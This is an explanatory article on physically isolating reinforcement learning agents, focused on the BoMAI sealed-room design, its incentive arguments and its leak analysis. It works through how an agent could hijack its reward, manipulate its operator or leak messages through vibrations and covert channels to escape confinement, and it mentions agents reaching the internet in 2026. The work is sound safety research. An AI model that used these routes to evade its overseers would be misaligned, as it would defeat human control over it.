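# Physical isolation of a reinforcement learning agent's computer as a safety measure

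## What does it mean to isolate a reinforcement learning agent, and why do it?

Isolating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means running it on a computer whose surroundings limit what the system can affect. Those surroundings include the room, its door, any cables entering it and the people inside. Computer scientists have studied a software version of the problem since the early 1970s, and writers on advanced AI later took it up under the names "boxing" and "confinement". Most of them imagined a barrier strong enough to hold a system that tries to get past it. A smaller line of work uses the barrier to change the system's incentives, so that the system gains nothing by getting past it. This approach suits reinforcement learning agents because they maximise an explicit quantity, and one can ask whether anything beyond the barrier could increase it.

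### How a reinforcement learning agent works

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to do a task by scoring its behaviour, so no one has to spell out how to do the task. At each discrete timestep, the agent outputs an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. For an agent that drafts research proposals, the action might be a page of text, the observation a reader's typed comments, and the reward that reader's mark between 0 and 1.

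*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) breaks reinforcement learning into three steps. The designer first constructs a reward signal meant to express satisfaction with the agent, then writes an algorithm that learns to pick the actions with the highest expected reward. Finally, the designer must ensure that doing the intended task brings more reward than anything else the agent could do. The safety problem arises at this third step, which is easy to overlook.

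Designers often divide time into episodes, bounded runs of timesteps whose rewards the agent adds up and maximises together. Write $m$ for the number of timesteps in an episode and $r_{(i,j)}$ for the reward at timestep $j$ of episode $i$, counting timesteps from 0. An agent that looks no further than the current episode chooses its actions at timestep $j$ to maximise the expected value of

$$r_{(i,j)} + r_{(i,j+1)} + \dots + r_{(i,m-1)}.$$

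An agent with a longer view would add the rewards of later episodes to this sum.

To calculate an expected value, the agent needs predictions from a world-model, a hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from its actions. Given the whole history of the interaction and a candidate action, a world-model assigns probabilities to the possible next observations and rewards. To learn a good world-model, the Bayesian agent that Cohen and colleagues use starts with a large collection of candidates, each with a weight. After each timestep, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. For example, if there are only two candidates with equal weights, and one gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.3, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25.

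The agent then plans by using its world-model to predict the reward for each course of action, and follows the one with the highest predicted reward. The task affects this calculation only through the reward.

### Why a capable agent would go after its own reward

If the proposal-writing agent could control its marks directly, by altering the file that stores them or gaining power over the reader, it would do so whenever it calculated that this would earn a higher total than writing good proposals. This is reward hijacking, which means obtaining reward by seizing control of how it is given instead of doing the task. Cohen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent takes over the world, neutralises everyone who could interfere, and collects the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. They call hijacking "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". The designer's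 third step has failed, even though the algorithm works as designed.

The agent's incentive to seize the reward channel depends on how much time remains and how likely the attempt is to succeed. In an invented example, honest work earns an average of 0.6 per timestep, while seizing the channel takes 50 timesteps that earn nothing and then yields 1 per timestep. With 1,000 timesteps left, honest work earns 600 and a successful seizure earns 950. Even if a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing, trying has the higher expected reward when the chance of success exceeds about 63%. With only 100 timesteps left, honest work earns 60 and even a certain seizure earns only 50, so the agent keeps writing proposals.

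A weak agent seeking the most reward does honest work because its attempts to seize the channel would mostly fail. A strong agent with the same aim would seize the channel, so good behaviour in a weak agent is poor evidence about a strong one. A short horizon reduces the incentive to seize the channel but does not remove it. An agent that could do so in 5 timesteps would collect 95 out of a possible 100, compared with 60 from honest work.

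Cohen and colleagues connect hijacking to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical regularity to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. In this case, the agent's own optimisation puts pressure on the correlation between reward and completed tasks. Cohen and colleagues also cite the researcher Victoria Krakovna's bibliography of artificial optimisers that "hacked" their objectives. These cases show that optimisers exploit gaps between a score and its purpose. The claim that an agent would seize power over people is an extrapolation from these cases, and it rests on a more general argument.

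That argument is the instrumental convergence thesis. Steve Omohundro put forward an early version in 2008, and Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, gave it its usual form, which is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals because these are useful for achieving the final ones. Cohen and colleagues summarise the thesis in terms of power, meaning a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals. Even a machine built only to calculate digits of pi would have reason to acquire more computers and avoid being unplugged, because both would let it calculate more digits. Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Together, the two theses give reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent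 system would adopt harmless goals by itself.

For a reward maximiser, the most valuable kind of power is influence over whoever or whatever issues the reward. The agent can raise its total by tampering with a program that issues the reward, or by persuading, threatening or replacing a person who does. That person can usually also end a successful hijacking by correcting the scoring or switching the machine off, so a plan to secure the reward has to deal with both possibilities. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes, reproduces part of Brian Clegg's review of Bostrom's later book, in which he complains that writers on the subject neglect simple ways of cutting the power, including shutting down the power station. This is a fair complaint if the agent has not anticipated being shut down, but it has less force if the agent plans ahead and has the means to act first.

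The thesis is about what agents have reason to do. It leaves open whether a particular trained system plans far enough ahead, or predicts well enough, to act on those reasons. It also assumes that power would help the agent. Cohen and colleagues set out to construct an exception, an agent for which no amount of outside power could increase the quantity it maximises.

### The setup, as distinct from the algorithm

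Their construction depends on the machine's location as well as its program. They use the term "setup" for the physical surroundings of the computer that runs the algorithm. The algorithm is the rule that turns a history of actions, observations and rewards into the next action. The setup determines what happens to that action once it leaves the machine, and therefore which observations and rewards can come back.

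Suppose each action a program takes is a string of up to a thousand characters. On a networked machine, an engineer might feed those strings to a command line, where the right one sends an email, rents a server or copies the program to another computer. If the program instead runs on a computer in a sealed room with no network connection, and a screen shows each string to the one person inside, the string that would have rented a server is only text for that person to read. The program has the same actions and chooses among them by the same rule, but they can affect far less of the world. Its behaviour will also come to differ, because it learns from the results of its actions. On the network it can discover that certain strings move money, but in the room it can learn only from the person's responses.

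The room does not cut the reach to zero. A string can still persuade the reader, and at some point the reader goes home.

Inspecting the code alone therefore cannot establish that such a design is safe. The same code could be harmless in one building and dangerous in another, and a well-meaning technician who ran a cable through the wall would change the design, just as if they had rewritten a function.

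### Confinement before BoMAI

The idea that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, and "not an intrinsic property of a program", goes back to Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson was thinking of a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner, not of intelligent machines.

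Lampson listed ways a program could leak data. It might encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It might also alternate between heavy computing and heavy input and output, so that another program on the same machine could read a message in the system's changing speed. He called paths like this last one covert channels, meaning channels not intended to transfer information.

A program is guaranteed to be confined if it keeps no memory between uses and never calls any other program. Lampson named this total isolation and judged it "quite impractical", since even ordinary input and output involve the operating system, which is itself a program through which data can leak. He proposed instead to trust the operating system and have it control everything the confined program could put into each channel, or, more easily, to limit how much a channel could carry. He doubted that anyone could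 rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

Much of this carries over to AI, with two differences. Lampson's untrusted program leaks data to its owner, but a reward maximiser's own objective may give it a reason to get a message out, even if nobody outside is trying to collect one. Lampson also assumed that the confined program could do without memory, which a learning agent needs in order to learn.

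The AI literature began from a more pessimistic position. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1993 that confinement was impractical in principle. He asked readers to imagine a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, he suggested, the prisoner would surely devise helpful advice that incidentally led to release. This escape depends on people acting on the advice, so the argument would apply even to a perfectly sealed room.

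*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the most natural reply, restricting the output itself, by considering an Oracle AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. It analysed various methods of controlling such an AI and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013), judged Oracle AIs strictly safer than general AIs but "not particularly safe", because the people who consult them remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or may come to depend on the answers.

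Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides ways of controlling an AI into two main kinds, according to a chapter summary on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Capability control, which includes boxing, limits what an AI can do, while motivation selection tries to give it goals that serve human interests. According to the reading group notes *Superintelligence 13*, Bostrom saw boxing as difficult because an AI has to interact with the world to be useful, and small interactions are hard to eliminate. He recommended capability control only as a supplement to work on the system's goals. The reading group's organiser added that boxing seems merely to stall a superintelligence, and meanwhile somebody less careful may build an unconfined one. The organiser conceded that this may be too gloomy, since a controlled AI might turn out to be almost as useful as an uncontrolled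 one that shares its users' goals.

### Keeping an agent in, or removing its reason to leave

Most of this history concerns an agent that "wants" to get out, meaning that, of the plans it compares, the one with the highest predicted reward involves acting on the outside world. The designers must close every route such an agent could find, because it needs only one, and a more capable agent finds more of them. Lampson's doubt that the list of channels could ever be completed is therefore most serious in this case. Software barriers have already failed in practice, as when several OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during the cyberattacks of 2026.

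Isolation can also serve to remove the reason for leaving. In the numerical example, seizing the reward channel beat honest work because rewards kept arriving after the seizure. Suppose the surroundings guarantee that by the time an agent's actions can affect anything outside, every reward it cares about has already been given. A plan that goes through the outside world then adds nothing to the total, however likely it is to succeed. Extra ability makes no difference to that sum. An agent that saw exactly how to take over the world would find that doing so scored no higher than staying put. (It need not score any lower, either. Such an agent is indifferent to the outside world, which is some way short of being careful with it.)

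This approach still needs walls. If a signal could leave the room, affect something outside and return in time to change a reward, the agent would again have a reason to get out. But the walls don't need to be as secure, because an agent with nothing to gain outside won't search them for gaps. That holds only if the agent's learned world-model also predicts that there is nothing to gain, since the agent uses that model to plan. Bostrom's catalogue of capability controls lists boxing separately from incentive methods, which arrange an AI's environment so that cooperation is in its interest, for example by discounting reward so heavily that long-term plans are not worth the risk of detection. Removing an agent's reason to leave its room requires elements of both.

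Cohen and colleagues' theoretical agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), combines them. It is "myopic" because it maximises reward only within the current episode. Its computer is sealed in a room with an operator, who reads its output and enters its observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode. Cohen and colleagues concede that no real computer could come close to running BoMAI, but they argue that, under a stated assumption about its world-models, it would probably become "unambitious" in the long run, meaning that it would have no incentive to gain power in the outside world.

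## How does a sealed room change what the agent has reason to do?

In BoMAI's setup, the door to the room can open only after the agent has acted, the operator has assigned rewards for its work, and those rewards have become final. The algorithm counts only rewards from the current episode. Whether such an agent has any reason to seek power outside the room depends on the details of this sequence.

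### From locked door to open door

When an operator enters the room and starts an episode, the door locks. At each timestep, the computer displays the agent's action on a screen as text of limited length. The operator reads it, then types a reply, also of limited length, and a reward between 0 and 1. The reply is the agent's observation. The computer has no connection to the outside, and its operating system is formally verified, meaning that its developers have proved mathematically that the code meets its specification.

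The operator is there to mark the agent's work, because nobody knows how to write a program that marks an argument or a research agenda. The operator is not there to stop the agent's bad ideas, and Cohen and colleagues write that "Having a human in the loop is not a safety measure". For simpler tasks, a machine could do the marking. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about a draft of the design, Cohen (2019) gave the example of an apparatus that reads the agent's text as an amino acid sequence, synthesises the protein, measures some feature of its behaviour and issues a reward accordingly. He added that this would require re-examining how impermeable the box is. If anything, a human operator makes the design less safe than a marking program would, because the operator eventually leaves the room remembering what the agent wrote.

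The room has one door, which the operator opens by pressing a button. If any timesteps remain in the episode when the button is pressed, the agent receives a reward of 0 and an empty observation for each of them, and the episode ends before the door opens. The order matters because if the door opened before the computer recorded those zeros, something outside the room could change them.

Each episode has a time limit as well as a set number of timesteps, because an operator could otherwise spend days on a single reply.

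Once the episode is complete, the operator may leave, and no new episode begins until an operator starts one. All the practical benefit comes from the time between episodes. Cohen imagined sending in an eminent cancer researcher, who asks for a research proposal, leaves to test it, and returns better informed if it fails. The researcher has to settle the reward before leaving, which has the drawback that the reward can reflect only how promising the proposal looked in the room. Anyone who wanted better proposals would be tempted to base the reward on the experiment's result, but that would give the agent a reason to influence what happens in the laboratory.

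### Which events can change which rewards

Cohen and colleagues draw these dependencies as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables can influence which others. Someone who knows the values of all the variables with arrows pointing directly at a given variable can learn more about it only from the variables it influences. For BoMAI, someone who knew everything about the room at a given moment would learn nothing more about the next reward by finding out what was happening in the street.

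The graph must include the agent's actions, the state of the room (including the operator), the observations and rewards, and the state of the outside world. During an episode, each action influences the room because the operator reads it, and the room influences the observation and reward that the operator enters. The room and the outside world also each affect their own later states. While the door is shut, no arrow leads from the room to the outside world. Between episodes, arrows run in both directions because the operator goes out and comes back changed by what happened outside.

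Now take an action in episode $i$ and follow the arrows. It can reach the rewards of the same episode by way of the room. To pass through the outside world, it has to wait for the gap between episodes, and from there the arrows lead only forward in time:

$$a_{(i,j)} \to \text{room}_i \to \text{outside world} \to \text{room}_{i+1} \to r_{(i+1,k)}$$

Here $a_{(i,j)}$ is the action at timestep $j$ of episode $i$, and $r_{(i+1,k)}$ is a reward in the next episode, which the agent is not trying to maximise when it chooses $a_{(i,j)}$. The action can affect rewards through the outside world only in episode $i+1$ or later. Opening the door early does not change this, because the remaining rewards of episode $i$ are then 0 whatever happens outside.

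Cohen and colleagues say the agent has no "actionable intervention incentive" on the state of the outside world. They borrow the term from Tom Everitt and co-authors, who use diagrams of this kind to study agents' incentives. Roughly, an agent has an intervention incentive on a variable if being able to set that variable could get it more reward, and the incentive is actionable if the agent's own actions can affect the variable. A later paper by Everitt's group uses the term "control incentive" instead.

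The operator's mood halfway through an episode is a variable of this sort, since the text on the screen affects the mood and the mood affects the marks. How well the operator slept last night may affect the marks just as much, but nothing the agent prints today can change that. Today's text may also influence what the operator does next week, but next week's actions have no effect on today's marks.

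So, according to the graph, the agent still has strong reason to influence the operator. Cohen and colleagues write that any power BoMAI would seek is "bounded in scope to within the box". The argument does not depend on the agent's ignorance, because an agent that knew a great deal about the outside world would still have no way to gain reward by acting on it. Operators bring new questions and facts, and Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that an outside world exists without observing it directly.

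An agent in this situation is called "properly unambitious", meaning that intervening in the outside world is in fact useless to it. The agent may not believe this, however, and rewards stored in a computer's memory may never be final.

### What it is worth to open the door early

In an invented example, an episode has 10 timesteps and honest work earns 0.8 at each, for a total of 8. The agent finds a plan to lure the operator out after the third timestep, then seize control of the rewards with outside help. It has earned 2.4 when the operator leaves and, under the door rule, earns nothing more, so the plan scores 2.4 however well the seizure goes.

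Without the door rule, rewards would keep arriving after the operator left. A successful seizure would bring the maximum of 1 at each of the seven remaining timesteps, for a total of 2.4 + 7 = 9.4. Suppose that a failed attempt earns nothing after the third timestep, and write $p$ for the chance of success. The attempt is worth more than honest work when

$$2.4 + 7p > 8, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.8.$$

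An agent with a 50% chance of success would therefore stay at work, but one with a 90% chance would not. With the door rule in place, $p$ no longer affects the calculation.

The door rule makes the remaining rewards final and sets them to the lowest possible value. Changing the rewards for the remaining timesteps shows that these two features have different effects.

| Reward at each remaining timestep | Total if the operator leaves after the third | Consequence for the agent |
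|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 (BoMAI's rule) | 2.4 | It loses 5.6 if the operator leaves |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 8 | It is indifferent to the operator's leaving |
| Fixed at 1 | 9.4 | It gains 1.4 by driving the operator out |
| Still open to change | Up to 9.4 | It gains by attempting a seizure if $p$ exceeds 0.8 |

An event outside the room can alter the total only in the last row, so making the rewards final is enough to remove the agent's motive to act on the outside world. But if the computer fixed them at 1, the agent's best plan would be to be so unpleasant that the operator left at once. Fixing them at 0 instead gives the agent a reason to keep the operator in the room.

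Wei Dai, commenting on Cohen's post, gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment. Even if the right answer is yes, the agent will answer no, because the operator would leave on hearing yes and the rewards would stop. Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks for which an operator can assign a reward without leaving. He said the agent can be rewarded for an answer that sounds plausible but not for the true answer to a difficult question, and he thought this limit applied to Dai's example.

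Even if the operator can recognise a correct yes and score it highly, the agent would still lose 5.6 by giving that answer at the third timestep, because it would give up the rewards from the remaining timesteps. The operator could avoid this by saving such questions for the last timestep, when the agent has no further rewards to lose.

### A wall without myopia, and myopia without a wall

Suppose that the room and the door rule stay the same, but the agent also values the rewards of later episodes. It still loses 5.6 in the current episode if it lures the operator out after the third timestep. But if the seizure succeeds while the door is open, the agent collects 10 in each later episode instead of the 8 it would have earned by honest work. After three later episodes it has gained 6, which more than makes up for the loss. The causal graph is unchanged, and the path through the outside world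 still ends at a reward in a later episode, but the agent is now trying to maximise that reward.

An agent like this could work honestly for nine timesteps and then, without opening the door early, use the tenth to plant an idea for the operator to act on at home. It gives up at most 0.8 in reward by doing this, and if the idea works, it gains 2 in the next episode.

Making the agent merely impatient would not be a reliable cure. Suppose that it values each episode at only 30% of the one before. Its gains of 2 per episode are then worth

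$$2\,(0.3 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^3 + \dots) \approx 0.86$$

in the current one, which is still more than 0.8. With these numbers the weight would have to fall below about 29%, and with an operator who gave only 0.5 for honest work it would have to fall below about 9%. BoMAI gives later episodes no weight at all, so its designers do not have to estimate any of this.

If the room has a leak, even a myopic agent can send a message out and get help before the episode ends. Suppose it works honestly for three timesteps, earns nothing on the fourth because it is sending the message, works honestly on the fifth, and has an outside accomplice controlling its rewards from the sixth to the tenth. Its total reward is 2.4 + 0 + 0.8 + 5 = 8.2, slightly more than the 8 from working honestly throughout. The agent loses 0.8 by sending the message and gains an extra 0.2 for each timestep the accomplice controls, so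 it needs at least five such timesteps to earn more than it would from honest work.

A longer episode makes sending a message much easier to justify. If the help would capture 500 timesteps, success is worth 100, so a message that loses the agent 0.8 is worth sending even with barely a 1% chance of success. Capability matters again here, as it did without the door rule, because a more capable agent is more likely to get its message to somebody who can help.

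The agent can gain reward by influencing the outside world only if its signals get out and their effects return before the episode ends. If nothing could return in time, the agent might still do damage outside, but it would gain no reward from it. It would also have nothing to gain by planning around outside events that affect the operator if it could not affect those events. Blocking either direction would therefore be enough in principle for the argument about incentives, but it is hard in practice to keep outside influences from getting in, since anyone who received a message could cut through the wall or switch off the power. Blocking outward signals prevents anyone from receiving the agent's message while it could still earn reward.

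Designers could also break the loop by making episodes very short. If an episode lasted a tenth of a second, a myopic agent in an ordinary office would have little chance of getting outside help in time. But the designers would be relying on an estimate of how fast the agent could get something done outside the office, and a more capable agent would be faster. Very short episodes also wouldn't suit BoMAI, whose operator needs minutes or hours to read pages of text and think about them. A networked computer can do a lot in that time, so the sealed room is hard to do without when a task needs a human marker.

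The agent has to be myopic because the door must eventually open. A permanently sealed room would also remove a far-sighted agent's motive to influence the outside world, but nobody would benefit from its work.

It also matters that BoMAI's design seals the person who reads the agent's messages in the room with the computer. In the "AI box" experiments that shaped many people's intuitions about confinement, one person plays an AI and tries, by text alone, to persuade a reader outside the box to release it. Cohen remarked in the discussion of his post that such an AI has an information channel directly to the outside world, so in a sense it is not boxed at all. If a reinforcement learning agent worked this way, a reader it had persuaded could make phone calls or hire people between messages, and the results could affect rewards the agent had yet to receive.

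### Does an agent with no reason to leave need a wall?

Another participant in the same discussion doubted that the design needed both parts. They argued that the box does not need to be secure if the AI does not want to get out, and that the AI does not need to be safe if it cannot get out, though it will not be very useful either. The commenter thought BoMAI did not want to get out because it was myopic, so the box did not need to be perfect. Cohen replied that he did think BoMAI was truly boxed.

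The wall is part of why BoMAI has no reason to leave the room, so the lack of a reason doesn't make the wall unnecessary. The dilemma depends on the mistaken assumption that the agent would still not want to get out if somebody removed the wall. BoMAI's algorithm doesn't refer to rooms or doors. It compares plans by their predicted reward for the episode, and in the numerical example, the plan that goes through the outside world scores 2.4 with the wall and door rule in place and up to 9.4 without them.

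*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer treatment of BoMAI, describes a variant of the design in which the agent's aim is to make its operator better at prediction. The operator reads the agent's text and then states a probability $c$ that a hypothetical event will happen. The agent's score is $\log c$ if the event happens and $\log(1-c)$ if it does not, so the agent does best when the operator gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

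This looks like a harmless aim, and the agent has no reward to hijack. Yet Cohen and colleagues say that without the box it would have an incentive to gain arbitrary power and replace the operator with something that predicts better. (The score also depends on events that take place after the door opens, which the wall cannot help with. To stop the agent from trying to bring about the predicted outcomes, they have it forecast the record of outcomes as though its own actions could not affect them.)

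Cohen and colleagues' other variant starts from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in which two AI systems argue opposite answers to a yes-or-no question and a human judge decides between them. One system is rewarded if the judge says yes and the other if the judge says no. Cohen said on the forum that such debaters would not be safe in the sense he had in mind, because either could benefit by getting the judge to build another AI that takes over the world, replaces the judge and settles the debate in that debater's favour. He and his colleagues suggest putting both debaters and the judge in one sealed room, and making both debaters lose if the door opens before the debate ends. This penalty wouldn't deter a debater that was going to lose anyway, but that debater would still gain nothing from the door opening.

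These arguments are about idealised agents, and nobody has tested them by experiment. But they show that the claim about the wall is not limited to BoMAI. In each case, adding the wall removes the agent's reason to seek power outside without changing its objective.

The other half of the dilemma, that an AI which cannot get out does not need to be made safe, holds only if nothing the AI does affects the outside world. A far-sighted agent in the sealed room is still dangerous even though it cannot send any information out during an episode, because its operator later leaves and can carry its influence outside. Cohen conceded in the discussion that side effects of what happens in the box cannot be ruled out, "since these side effects are the only reason it's useful". BoMAI falls between the dilemma's two cases because its actions can affect the outside world, but only once those effects can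 no longer earn it reward in the episode for which it chose them.

The commenter concluded that the box need not be perfect, provided that hacking the human is easier than getting out. Suppose the agent in the leaky room has already manipulated its operator into giving 0.99 at every timestep. Sending a message would lose it 0.99, and each captured timestep would gain it only 0.01, so in an episode of 10 timesteps the leak is not worth using. If the operator is strict and gives 0.5, a message loses the agent 0.5 and each captured timestep gains it 0.5, so two captured timesteps are enough for a net gain. The commenter's argument is therefore a poor reason to build a weaker box, because an imperfect box is adequate when the operator is already compromised, and its leak matters most when the operator is doing the job well.

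A different commenter wondered whether the box had to work, or whether the agent only had to believe that it did. Since the agent plans with its world-model, a false belief would have the same effect as a true one while it lasted. But BoMAI updates the weights of its candidate world-models after every timestep, and it plans each episode with the one that is most probable at the start. A box that works would produce no evidence against the belief, but a leak that brought some reward back into the room would, and a later episode might then begin with a world-model that included the leak.

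The wall only has to ensure that, within a single episode, no plan that goes through it earns more reward than the best plan that stays inside. But to check this, the designers would have to work out how much reward the best plan of each kind could earn, for an agent that may be better at finding plans than they are. This is presumably why Cohen and colleagues specify a room that no information can leave while the door is shut, rather than trying to say how much leakage would be tolerable.

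## Can a room be built that lets no information out?

The argument about BoMAI's incentives depends on a room that no information can leave while the door is shut. Cohen and colleagues sketch one in an appendix and call it elaborate but "well within the budget of a nation or a large company", though they give no dimensions or costs. They argue only that the information leaving the room would stay below a limit that the designers choose, which is slightly weaker than the assumption in their causal graph that nothing in the room can affect the outside world during an episode.

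### From the glass box outwards

The operator works inside a glass box. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass, followed by a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and an outer concrete box. A Faraday cage, an enclosure of conducting metal that blocks radio waves, surrounds the outer box. Each layer has an airtight door. The computer is in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, so the operator can see the screen through the glass but cannot take the machine apart.

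The operator types observations and rewards without a keyboard, by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass. The lasers and their detectors are also in the inner concrete wall. Blocking one particular beam, like pressing the door button, ends the episode, disarms a set of explosives, fills both vacuums with air and unlocks the doors.

The explosives are there to protect the vacuums. Pressure sensors monitor both vacuums, and if the pressure rises in either, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation with the operator inside. An operator who broke the glass or anyone who drilled through the outer wall would set this off. Cohen and colleagues say the operator's job would still be much safer than coal mining or space travel.

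Even the explosion would convey some information to people outside. A ten-hour episode contains 36,000 seconds, so the operator could send about 15 bits by choosing the second at which to break the glass. But the computer's memory would be gone by the time the message got out, so the message could not earn the agent any reward. The moment at which the operator opens the door also conveys information, but only after the rewards are final. Leaks like these therefore don't undermine the argument about incentives.

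The layout leaves the operator only a body and clothes to signal with. In the forum discussion of an earlier version, Cohen suggested that ice on the floor could keep the room cool, and thought that an oxygen tank might be acceptable too. The tank would slightly weaken the argument, because it stores energy and would give the operator a heavy object to bang on the floor.

### What could carry a message

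Cohen and colleagues make three assumptions about physics:

- Information can cross space only in matter waves (sound and other vibrations), packets of matter, light, or gravitational waves.
- The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only a body and clothes.
- The operator cannot control the emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

Ruling out nuclear reactions is meant to limit the operator's energy. An adult at rest uses about 100 watts, or one kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) over ten hours. Vigorous movement would use several times more, but the designers can still calculate a maximum and build the room to cope with it.

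"Light" includes radio and other electromagnetic radiation, and Cohen and colleagues rely on the Faraday cage to block it at the relevant frequencies. Matter, such as a note or a puff of air, cannot get out without making a hole in the glass, which would trigger the explosives.

The operator might also signal by blocking particles passing through the building, such as neutrinos and muons. Somebody outside with a sensitive enough detector could use these particles to work out where the operator was standing, so the operator could send a message by walking about. Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate by the science writer Randall Munroe that a typical person blocks one neutrino every few years. If that means three years, the chance of blocking one during a ten-hour episode is about 1 in 2,600, and the detector would also have to detect that it was missing. For muons, Cohen and colleagues suggest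 covering the outer wall with lead, or trusting that nobody will put muon detectors around the building. Relying on trust is a weaker safeguard than the others, because it depends on what happens outside the room.

Cohen and colleagues say that gravitational waves from a person's movements are far too weak for any detector made of known materials to pick up. A detector has to be long, but waves from a nearby source fade along its length faster than the extra length helps. Cohen and colleagues include neutrinos, muons and gravitational waves for completeness and regard them as distractions from the problem of vibrations.

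Their list has a gap, however, because a moving object can affect its surroundings without sending out waves. An operator weighing 70 kg, standing 5 metres from an instrument, pulls on it with an acceleration of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ metres per second squared, and the pull changes when the operator moves. The argument about gravitational waves doesn't limit this pull, because it is ordinary gravity. The pull is only about two parts in 100 billion of the Earth's, and the designers could hide the changes by moving heavier weights around at random outside, but only if they realised they needed to. On the forum, Cohen proposed this remedy for gravitational waves.

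### Why the support is the hardest part

Unless the installation is in orbit, at least one solid support must pass through the near-vacuum layers to hold up the glass box. Sound cannot cross a vacuum, but vibrations travel well through solids. An operator who stamps on the floor sends a pulse down the support. The operator might also send a carefully chosen amount of heat. Cohen and colleagues consider vibrations the greatest difficulty, whether they travel through the support or through the little air left in the vacuums.

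Only a limited band of vibration frequencies matters, because a very slow vibration cannot convey much before the episode ends and a very fast one takes more energy than the operator has. The section of the support next to the glass box weakens any vibration in this band, and the section next to the inner concrete box adds random vibrations strong enough to mask whatever is left.

To weaken the vibrations, Cohen and colleagues suggest a version of the method used in noise-cancelling headphones. A sensor detects the wave at one point on the support, and a device further along produces a second wave whose peaks meet the troughs of the first. In an ideal support with no thickness, the two could cancel perfectly. In a real one, the vibration differs from one edge to the other, so a single opposing wave cannot cancel all of it. They would therefore alternate the cancelling devices with long, narrow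 stretches of support, which even out the wave from edge to edge. They argue that enough of these alternations could weaken the signal as much as anyone wanted.

They call this "an interesting engineering problem" and do not claim to have solved it rigorously, though it is the part of the room that worries them most. They offer only a strategy, which depends on machinery, unlike the concrete and the vacuums. If a cancelling device or the noise generator broke down during an episode, the limit on information would no longer hold, and the appendix does not say what should happen then. On the forum, Cohen had suggested putting a decibel meter in the inner wall and blowing everything up if it got too loud. That would catch a very noisy operator, but a quiet signal could still escape if the noise generator failed.

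### How much information noise can hide

Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel shows how much information could still get through:

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which anyone could send information reliably. $B$ is the width of the frequency band in hertz, $S$ is the power of the signal and $N$ is the power of the noise. The formula assumes random noise spread evenly across the band.

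Suppose that the operator's vibrations can use a band of 20,000 hertz, roughly the range of human hearing, and that the noise is a million times as powerful as the signal. Then

$$C = 20{,}000 \times \log_2(1.000001) \approx 0.03 \text{ bits per second},$$

or about 104 bits an hour. That is enough for 13 characters of ordinary computer text. For a signal this weak, the capacity is almost exactly proportional to $S/N$, so making the noise ten times as powerful cuts the rate to about 10 bits an hour. Getting it down to one bit an hour takes noise about 100 million times as powerful as the signal. No amount of noise brings the rate to zero.

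Cohen and colleagues therefore claim that the room could stop the operator from communicating more than $X$ bits during an episode, but they do not give a value for $X$. A room that leaked one bit per episode could meet this standard, yet the causal graph has no arrow for that leak. Anyone who uses the graph to reason about a real room is treating a leak of up to $X$ bits as no leak.

Engineers often accept a small leak, as Lampson did with covert channels. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway to help inspectors check what an AI data centre is computing. The gateway records a fingerprint of all the traffic in and out, and scrambles details, such as timing, that the centre's owner could use to hide a message. They require that the owner be unable to hide "significant amounts of information", which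 leaves room for a small leak.

### What a leak has to do to matter

For BoMAI, an acceptable value of $X$ depends on whether anyone outside could use the information to change a reward before the episode ends.

If the limit is one bit, people outside can receive only one of two messages. The agent could not explain a plan with one bit, but it could start a plan someone has already prepared. For example, an operator might have told a friend, "If you feel a thump, start hammering on the wall." BoMAI would have no reason to arrange this in an earlier episode, because it would gain nothing from it in that episode. But if the operator had arranged it independently and mentioned it during the current episode, the agent could try to exploit it.

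At 104 bits an hour, the agent would not need a prior arrangement with someone outside. In five hours it could send 65 characters, about a short sentence, and in a ten-hour episode that would leave five hours for a stranger to understand the message and act on it. The time limit on episodes therefore contributes to security as well as convenience. Halving it to five hours would halve the longest possible message and leave less time for a response.

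The stranger's action then has to affect something inside the room, and the argument about energy does not rule this out. The designers can calculate how hard one person can stamp on a glass floor, but people outside can use hammers, heavy machinery or loudspeakers, so noise strong enough to mask the operator's signal might not mask theirs. Breaking in would set off the explosives and destroy the rewards, but they could tap out a bribe to the operator in Morse code without breaking anything.

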